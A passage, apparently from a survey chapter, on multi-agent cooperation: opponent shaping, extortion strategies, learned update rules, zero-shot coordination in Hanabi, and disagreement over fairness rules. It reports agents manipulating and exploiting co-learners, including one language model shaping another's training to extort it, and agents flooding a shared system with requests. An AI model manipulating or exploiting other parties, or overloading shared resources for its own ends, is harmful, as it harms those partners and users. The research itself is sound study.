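Cooperation can fail when players all act alike, as well as when one player makes a mistake. Anthropic attributes the simultaneous defections described earlier in its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to a general lack of variety among copies of a model. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared code project the same name. In a third, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

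Anthropic does not say whether the agents in the dilemma knew when the game would end. If they did, they could all have reasoned the same way about the last rounds and defected at the same point. Whether players recover from defecting together depends on their strategy. Two tit-for-tat players will keep copying each other's defection for the rest of the game, but two win-stay lose-shift players will each get a payoff of 1, switch, and cooperate again in the next round.

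## Learning to shape how the other agent learns

Tit-for-tat gives a partner a reason to cooperate, but independent learners seldom discover it, because each treats the other's behaviour as given. An agent that uses opponent shaping instead chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent will learn. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including one with largely the same interests. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes shaping as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning. "Manipulate" is the right word, because the same calculation can draw a partner into a fair arrangement or a very bad one.

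### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected total rewards, which depend on both. An independent learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, as if θ₂ stayed the same. A LOLA agent expects its partner to take a learning step of its own:

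Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the partner's learning rate. The LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it will get after this step. If the step is small, that reward is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The slope of this expression with respect to θ₁ tells the agent how to change its policy:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

An independent learner uses only the first part. The added part is the product of the partner's learning rate, how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy, and how much the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

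In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the added part is zero. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the partner's payoff is 1 − q + 2p. Its slope with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so the agent cannot influence what its partner learns. Shaping requires a policy that responds to the partner, which a single round doesn't allow, so the agent learns to defect like any other learner.

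Suppose instead that the game is long, and that the first agent cooperates with probability r after its partner has cooperated and never after a defection. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The first agent then cooperates in a share rq of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − rq + 2q and V₂ = 1 − q + 2rq

The slope of V₁ with respect to r is −q, so an independent learner reciprocates less and less. The slope of V₂ with respect to q is 2r − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate only while r is above 1/2. Once the first agent has stopped reciprocating, both end up defecting. A LOLA agent in the same position follows

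−q + 2η(2 − r)

When r and q are both 0.5 and η is 0.4, this equals 0.7, so the agent reciprocates more and its partner starts learning to cooperate.

How much the agent eventually reciprocates depends on η. When q is close to 1, the two parts cancel at r = 2 − 1/(2η). If η is 0.5, r rises to 1, which is tit-for-tat, and both agents get 2. If η is 0.4, r settles at 0.75, and the LOLA agent gets 2.25 while its partner gets 1.5. Both get more than they would from mutual defection, but the formula doesn't favour an equal split.

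### LOLA's results and limits

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The figures below add 3 to their payoffs to match the ones used here. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 per round, almost the same as the payoff for mutual defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they estimated the slopes from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, their average dropped to 1.83.

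A separate test mixed the two kinds of learner. It also included second-order LOLA, which expects its partner to be a LOLA agent.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | Independent | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | 1.83 | 1.86 |

An agent does better by switching from independent learning to LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner uses. An independent learner also gains when its partner switches, though less than the partner does. Second-order LOLA gave no further advantage, which suggests that LOLA is hard to exploit. Foerster and colleagues cautioned that an adversary that searches more widely than gradient methods do might still exploit it.

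In Coins, the game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent points, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, while independent learners picked up coins indiscriminately. But these LOLA agents could read the parameters of their partner's network. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves, they picked up their own colour only around 60% of the time.

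An agent using LOLA needs its partner's policy or a model of it, along with the partner's rewards, learning rule and learning rate. The second derivatives are noisy when an agent estimates them from play, and the method looks only one learning step ahead.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a version of chicken where a crash costs each player 100 and two players who both swerve get 0. LOLA agents tended to drive straight to teach the other player to swerve, which worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

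Several later methods fix individual faults. *LOQA* (2024) explains that COLA addresses the inconsistent assumption about the partner, while stable opponent shaping combines LOLA with a look-ahead method that has better convergence guarantees. *LOQA* introduces an approach that needs less computation, in which an agent shapes its partner by influencing how much each action is worth to the partner.

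### Extortion

The agent that settled at r = 0.75 was using an extortion strategy. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that the player needs to remember only the previous round to do this. An extorter chooses a relationship in which its own gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain.

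For example, an extorter can cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share q of the rounds, in any pattern, the extorter cooperates in a share 0.8q. Compared with mutual defection, the extorter gains 2q − 0.8q = 1.2q and the partner gains 1.6q − q = 0.6q, so the extorter gains twice as much whatever the value of q.

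| Partner cooperates in | Extorter's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Half the rounds | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| All rounds | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The partner's best response is to always cooperate, although it would get 2 if both cooperated equally. If the probability is 1 instead of 0.8, the strategy becomes tit-for-tat and both gain equally. If it is 0.6, the extorter gains seven times as much as its partner, but the partner still does slightly better by cooperating than by defecting.

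Extortion therefore gives the two agents a higher total payoff than mutual defection, but not a higher one than fair cooperation, and it works only if the partner is willing to accept a poor deal. If the partner refuses, it loses 0.6 per round and the extorter loses 1.2. Refusing won't change the strategy of an extorter whose strategy is fixed, but if the extorter is still learning, refusing could push it to offer more. Extortion also works badly against itself. If two agents each return cooperation only 80% of the time, cooperation eventually dies out and both get 1.

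People do not always refuse extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against programs that used either extortion or a generous strategy. When the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

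### Shaping over many updates

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the whole course of the partner's learning as one long game. On each move, the M-FOS agent chooses its policy for the next episode, which is a complete repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After the episode, the partner updates its policy in its usual way, and the M-FOS agent observes both policies before choosing again. It tries to maximise its total reward over 100 of these updates, so it can accept a loss now if this makes its partner more cooperative later. Because it learns by trial and error, it doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule or compute second derivatives.

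The table gives average payoffs from Lu and colleagues' tests, again with 3 added.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| LOLA | Independent | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| M-FOS | Independent | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

LOLA left an independent learner better off than another independent learner would have, but M-FOS left it worse off, with less than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating, then alternated between extorting the partner and defecting. The partner kept adjusting, but always too late. The more severe exploitation relied on this slow learning. When Lu and colleagues replaced the partner with a learner that could see the next policy and compute a best response, M-FOS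 averaged 2.29 with a strategy close to ordinary extortion.

M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best-performing networks. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS with PPO, and that version and LOLA cooperated, with results of 1.97 and 1.98 respectively. The table reports the better of the two versions' results for each pairing.

M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other when Lu and colleagues first trained each one only with independent learners, then gradually replaced these partners with other M-FOS agents. Most of the final policies resembled tit-for-tat. The choice of training partners matters because, according to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly exploits independent learners when trained against them and reciprocates when trained against another M-FOS agent.

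An exploited partner can lose heavily in Coins. Two PPO learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. When M-FOS met a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62. Their total was higher than that of two PPO learners, but only the M-FOS agent benefited.

### Aligning advantages

Training over many complete learning histories takes a lot of computation. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses actions with higher expected reward more often. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its expected reward and β sets how strongly that reward influences the choice. An agent can then change its partner's behaviour by changing the reward the partner can expect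 from each action.

Their formula uses a quantity called the advantage, which is how much more an agent can expect after a particular combination of actions than it could expect before. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's own advantage at time t with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

The sum covers the earlier steps k < t, and the discount factor γ gives older steps less weight. A₁ is the agent's advantage and A₂ is its partner's. The added term is a product of advantages that the agent can estimate from play, and it contains no second derivative.

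Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the new advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, and the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the new advantage is −2.8, and the agent becomes even less likely to help than an ordinary learner would. The added term favours actions that benefit the partner when the agent's past advantages have a positive total, and actions that hurt the partner when the total is negative. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update also amounts to multiplying the two agents' advantages.

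In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat across ten random seeds. In Coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted partners that always defected. They also cooperated with partners that always cooperated, although exploiting those partners would have earned a higher reward.

Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term vanishes when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot move two agents out of permanent defection. Like most shaping methods, theirs needs information about the partner, because the agent estimates the partner's advantages from the partner's rewards. In a negotiation game where players' valuations are normally private, the researchers made the valuations public so that the method would not have an unfair edge over PPO.

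The formula extends to larger groups by adding up the terms for all the other agents. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulation in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. They found no real dilemma under the simulation's original settings, so they multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than those trained with PPO and spent less on climate measures, though the total does not show whether every company and investor gained.

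### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

In these experiments, agents often exploited weaker learners but cooperated with each other. Meulemans and colleagues (2024) offered a three-step explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. First, an agent does best against an independent learner by extorting it, which means making it more cooperative while taking most of the benefit. Second, when two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Third, agents need a mixed population to learn both extortion and cooperation, because extortion works well against independent learners, while the presence of other extorters makes cooperation more attractive.

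The second step is possible, even though two fixed extorters end up defecting, because these agents are still learning. Suppose two agents start a game by cooperating, then return each other's cooperation with probability 0.8 and always answer defection with defection. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, cooperation fades and each agent averages about 1.36 per round. If one agent raises its probability of returning cooperation to 0.9, it gets 1.39 and its partner gets 1.46. The change benefits the partner more, but it also benefits the agent that makes it, so both agents have a selfish reason to keep raising their probabilities until they play tit-for-tat and get 2 each.

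This works only if the agents already reciprocate often enough. In this simplified game, an agent gains by returning more cooperation if its partner returns it with a probability above 5/9 (about 0.56). Below that, it gains by returning less, and both agents learn to defect. The threshold for making an independent learner cooperate is also 5/9, so an agent that has learned to extort independent learners already reciprocates often enough for another extorter to benefit from cooperating with it. Real learners can change much more than one probability, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it works in general.

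Meulemans and colleagues trained their own shaping method, COALA-PG, together with M-FOS. Each agent sometimes met the other and sometimes met an independent learner. The two agents ended up cooperating, with almost identical average rewards of 0.850 for COALA-PG and 0.853 for M-FOS.

Mutual pressure requires that each agent can affect the other's learning. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to pair COALA-PG with LOLA because the match would have been unfair. A COALA-PG agent would see many complete LOLA learning histories, while the LOLA agent could not observe COALA-PG's slower updates. The researchers expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA just as it extorts independent learners.

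### Learning within a single game

M-FOS and COALA-PG depend on a division between fast learners and slower agents that watch them learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether one kind of agent could fill both roles. Their agents use sequence models, neural networks that take in the whole history of a game before choosing each move. Such an agent can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts only between games. This is called in-context learning.

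Weis and colleagues trained their agents on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. An agent played another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities, like the policies in the LOLA experiment. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the moves. The researchers used two learning methods. One was a standard form of independent learning, and the other used the sequence model to predict how the rest of the game would go after each possible action.

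Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then removed one part of the training setup at a time. The agents learned to defect when they were told who their partners were, and also when they trained only with another learner.

To examine the mechanism, Weis and colleagues also reproduced the stages separately with the prediction-based method. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and find a best response within a single game. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that reliably adapts can be led into adapting in the extorter's favour. They then paired two extorters and let both continue to learn. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their weights.

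This is better evidence that cooperation can come from self-interest than results from a method that rewards agents for each other's payoffs. The agents needed no access to each other's weights or learning rules, and their objective did not include shaping another agent's learning. The two comparisons are less conclusive than the staged experiment. For the prediction-based method, removing the random strategies also removed the initial training it received from them, so that comparison changed two things at once. All the results come from one game with two actions.

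### A learned update rule

Researchers wrote LOLA's update rule by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce the updates. After a 20-round match, the method, DUOS, gives the network the agent's own observations and payoff table. For each of the five situations that a policy covers, the network outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating. After training, DUOS has no access to its partner's policy, rewards or learning rule.

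Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's reward over a "lifetime" of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training was against copies, 40% against independent learners, 10% against partners that almost always cooperated, and 10% against partners that almost always defected. They then repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit the rule and added them to the set of training partners.

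In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and an independent learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. However their cooperative rounds overlapped, the independent learner earned at most about 0.63 per round at these rates, less than the 1 it could get by always defecting. To check that DUOS caused this by changing its policy over time, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with its policy frozen after the first match. The independent learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

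Two copies of DUOS, on the other hand, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% towards the end. But when DUOS trained against a copy, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of their payoffs. Exploiting a cooperative copy therefore earned 2.5 instead of 5, while mutual cooperation earned 3. This part of the training in effect gave the other agent's payoff as much weight as the agent's own, which removes the dilemma. The result shows that a rule can exploit one kind of partner and cooperate with another, but it is weak evidence that self-interest produced the cooperation.

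Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS without such shared credit, using its own schedule for learning to cooperate with copies of itself. It scored slightly higher than DUOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

They also held a tournament with nine methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, five in Coins and seven in each of the other three games. The next table covers the four methods that played all five games. It shows each method's average score, leaving out matches against copies of itself, on a scale where the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the players cannot both gain. SHAPER is a simpler version of M-FOS that uses a single network both to play the game and to shape its partner.

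| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Independent | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS had the best average. It came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the ranking counts points, and a narrow loss in a cooperative match earns more points than a win in a hostile one. In chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS drove straight, DUOS did not give way, and they mostly crashed. The independent learners did better than all three. DUOS played chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rule trained on chicken did better in that game.

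In Coins, DUOS did not learn to shape its partner, and its rule was almost the same as an ordinary gradient method. Lee and colleagues also excluded two important competitors, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, from the tournament because they could not reproduce the methods' published results. This is a reason for caution about both those methods and the ranking.

### Shaping between language models

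Shaping also works on language models that keep learning from their interactions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Two copies played five episodes of 20 rounds. One was an independent learner that saw the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far, and updated its weights only after all five episodes. The shaper could therefore learn how its play affected the other model's training.

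The next table shows average payoffs per round after training. In the "altered" Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that it got more from mutual cooperation than from any other outcome.

| Game | Two independent learners, each | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
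| Prisoner's Dilemma, altered | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of independent learners settled on hunting hares. With a shaper, the models consistently learned to hunt the stag together, and both gained. In chicken, independent pairs reached either of the two unequal equilibria, and the shaper always secured the one that favoured it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got the other model to cooperate almost all the time while defecting itself. The other model would have earned ten times as much by always defecting.

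The shaper used essentially the same method each time, so the difference in outcomes came from the payoffs. In the stag hunt, the shaper got its highest payoff when both agents hunted the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperative partner gave the shaper a higher payoff than cooperating, and the models reached mutual cooperation only after the researchers changed the shaper's reward. The choice of new reward also mattered, because rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs led to an equilibrium in which it cooperated and its partner defected, much as an agent with a fixed concern for others invites exploitation.

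Shaping succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. An independent learner given a similar summary of past outcomes did not become a shaper, so the extra information alone does not explain the result. But the experiments tested only one small model, which chose between two single-word actions and could not negotiate. In games with several fair outcomes, shapers may also fail to agree on how to divide the gain, as explained in the section "Cooperation between agents trained separately".

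A developer could prevent this kind of exploitation by not training a deployed model on its interactions with strangers, but others might still exploit the way the model adapts during a game. Weis and colleagues froze an agent so that it could no longer update its weights, and the other agent still learned to extort it by this route.

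## Cooperation between agents trained separately

Agents that cooperate well with their training partners often fail to cooperate with agents they didn't train with. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, for example, lost most of their extra profit when paired with new rivals. Researchers measure such losses by comparing an agent's results in self-play, where it is paired with copies of itself or its training partners, to its results in cross-play, where it is paired with agents trained separately.

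Cross-play can fail because the agents have learned different conventions for reaching an outcome they both want, or because each is aiming for a different joint gain.

### Conventions that don't match

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play learn to pull one of the nine because it is worth more. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so each training run settles on one by chance. Agents from two separate runs match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever.

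The method that Hu and colleagues propose, Other-Play, finds this solution by changing the agent's training partner. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. The agent then trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling φ, and maximises

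average over all φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here π is the agent's policy, φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling, and J is the reward the two earn together. An agent that always pulls lever 3 is paired with a copy that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever is paired with a copy that does the same, because no relabelling moves that lever.

### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

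Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and the game ends early if they make three mistakes. A player can use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Agents that train together can also give hints a secret meaning, such as "discard your first card".

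The colours are interchangeable, so the game has 5! = 120 symmetries. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed, and paired all the agents trained with the same method. SAD is a strong self-play method. In the variants with card prediction, the agent also learned to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
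|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical despite the differences in cross-play. One SAD agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner understood the same hint as "play your second card". Other-Play prevents conventions that depend on a particular colour, but not those that treat all colours alike, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

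Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high score with such similar agents is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

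### Recent work on zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without any practice. Researchers usually assume that the partner's designer used the same learning method, which is a much weaker requirement than training the agents together.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy, initially a random one, had made them, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. In three-player Hanabi, the simplest version scored lower than Other-Play in self-play (20.52 versus 23.98) but higher in cross-play with separately trained partners (20.41 versus 17.36).

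Specialised methods may not always be necessary. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO, which usually includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random. When they made this bonus larger than usual, Hanabi agents from different seeds coordinated nearly perfectly, and better than with the earlier specialised methods. In an example that helps explain why, two agents each choose one of three options, and both receive the number in the table.

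| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads a pair to First/First or Second/Second. Agents from different runs then match half the time and average 0, although they could always get 1 by choosing the third option. With a partner who chooses at random, the first two options average 1/3 and the third gives 1. A strong bonus keeps the partner's choices random enough that the third option has the highest average. Judging an action by its average result with many partner actions kept learners from the best outcome in the climbing game, but here it leads separately trained agents to the same choice.

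Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same policy from any starting point, but this policy can be bad. In the lever game, with a partner who chooses at random, each of the nine equal levers is worth 0.1 on average and the other lever only 0.09, so a very strong bonus would favour the nine levers that separately trained agents can't coordinate on. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, a bonus strong enough to make all training runs agree led to extremely poor play.

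Agents from separate developers would also differ in their code. To test whether this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of a program, using eight seeds for each. They varied details such as the type of network and how the learning rate changed during training, and discarded 11 versions that played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions scored an average of 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice of changing only the seed. However, the test covered one method in one game, and a single team chose all the variations, which may be smaller than the differences between programs written by separate companies.

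An agent also cannot agree on a learning method with a human partner. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore provides simulated human Hanabi players, trained on more than 100,000 human games and refined with reinforcement learning. The organisers run these simulated players on their own servers and rank agents on a public leaderboard.

### When fair rules disagree

Agents trained separately face obstacles to cooperation besides conventions. Suppose agents A and B can both gain by agreeing on either outcome X or outcome Y, but each get a payoff of 1 if they don't agree.

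| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Smaller payoff | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

X has the largest total payoff, while Y has both the largest minimum payoff and the largest product of gains. If A's developer trained it to maximise the total and B's developer trained it to maximise the minimum, A holds out for X, B holds out for Y, and both get 1. Either agent would have gained by giving in, since A would get 4 from Y and B would get 2 from X.

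As in the concert game, the product of gains is higher with a lottery, if the agents can use one. Choosing X three-eighths of the time and Y otherwise raises the product to about 10.1.

Two developers can disagree while using the same rule if they measure payoffs on different scales. Suppose one of them divides all of A's payoffs by 4, so that X is now worth 2 to each agent, while Y is worth 1 to A and 4 to B. The total now favours Y (5 against 4), and the smaller payoff favours X (2 against 1). The product of gains still favours Y, because rescaling A's payoffs changes all the products by the same factor.

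### Mixed-motive coordination problems

In the 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues examine games in which different reasonable rules select incompatible outcomes. They use a repeated version of the lopsided concert game, in which the players receive 4 and 1 if both choose Bach and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky.

The experiments tested LOLA and a version of amTFT that cooperates according to one of two rules. One rule maximised the total payoff, and the other also penalised inequality. The table shows average payoffs from 40 training runs.

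| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximising the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalising inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, different rules | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA has no explicit rule for dividing the gain, so different runs settled on Bach, on Stravinsky, or on alternating between them. Policies from different runs often clashed in cross-play. The amTFT agents coordinated well with separately trained agents that followed the same rule but failed completely when the rules differed. Neither method had this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only obvious solution.

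In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues introduced a variant of Coins with two kinds of coin. The two agents must pick up a "cooperation coin" together, and one of them benefits more from it. Each agent can pick up a "disagreement coin" of its own colour by itself. Always taking cooperation coins maximises the agents' total reward, while a rule that takes inequality into account lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a disagreement coin. Some amTFT agents mistook their partner's attempts at fairness for defections and punished them.

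### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues tested a remedy called a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their agent has a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from this set. It punishes only what it still regards as a defection.

The next table gives the cross-play scores in the Coins variant. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and a score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two rules.

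| First agent's rule | Second agent maximises total | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Penalise inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accept either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairing agents with different rules failed in only one of the two arrangements. When the agents swapped rules, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.92, possibly because one agent was then willing to make a concession that the other didn't ask for. In the failed pairing, making just one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

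Flexibility can lower an agent's own payoff. Stastny and colleagues describe a procedure in their working draft that shows how. A and B each announce which outcomes they will accept, then choose at random from the outcomes on both lists. In the X and Y example, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | B accepts only Y | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts only X** | 1, 1 | 8, 2 |
| **A accepts both** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |

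If both agents are flexible, A averages 6 and B averages 3. But if only A insists on X, A gets 8, and if only B insists on Y, B gets 4. If both insist, each gets 1. These payoffs have the same structure as the hawk-dove game. When agents are indifferent between the options, as with the equal levers, they lose nothing by accepting all of them.

More sophisticated policies can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose B's policy is part of an equilibrium at Y, where A earns 4. A then can't earn more than 4 against that policy, or it would have a reason to leave the equilibrium. If B's developer made the policy more accommodating to partners that hold out for X, so that they earned more than 4, every partner would have a reason to hold out.

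In these experiments, the agents knew each other's rewards. Real developers may have to guess what the other side wants, and may gain by misrepresenting their own preferences.

### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can also compromise by taking turns. If A and B alternate between X and Y, they average 6 and 3, the same as with a fair coin toss. The Battle of the Exes, a game that Hawkins and Goldstone used to study people, tests whether players discover this kind of arrangement. Two players start at equal distances from a high reward and a low one. If they go to different rewards, each gets the one it reaches, but if they go to the same one, neither gets anything. In the "ballistic" version they choose once per round, while in the "dynamic" version they can change direction on the way.

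One player can take the high reward every time, or the two players can alternate. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) found that ordinary Q-learners could learn to take turns in the ballistic version of the game, but only with suitable settings and more than 100,000 rounds, while people needed about 25 rounds. In the dynamic version, the learners sometimes kept switching direction and never reached a reward.

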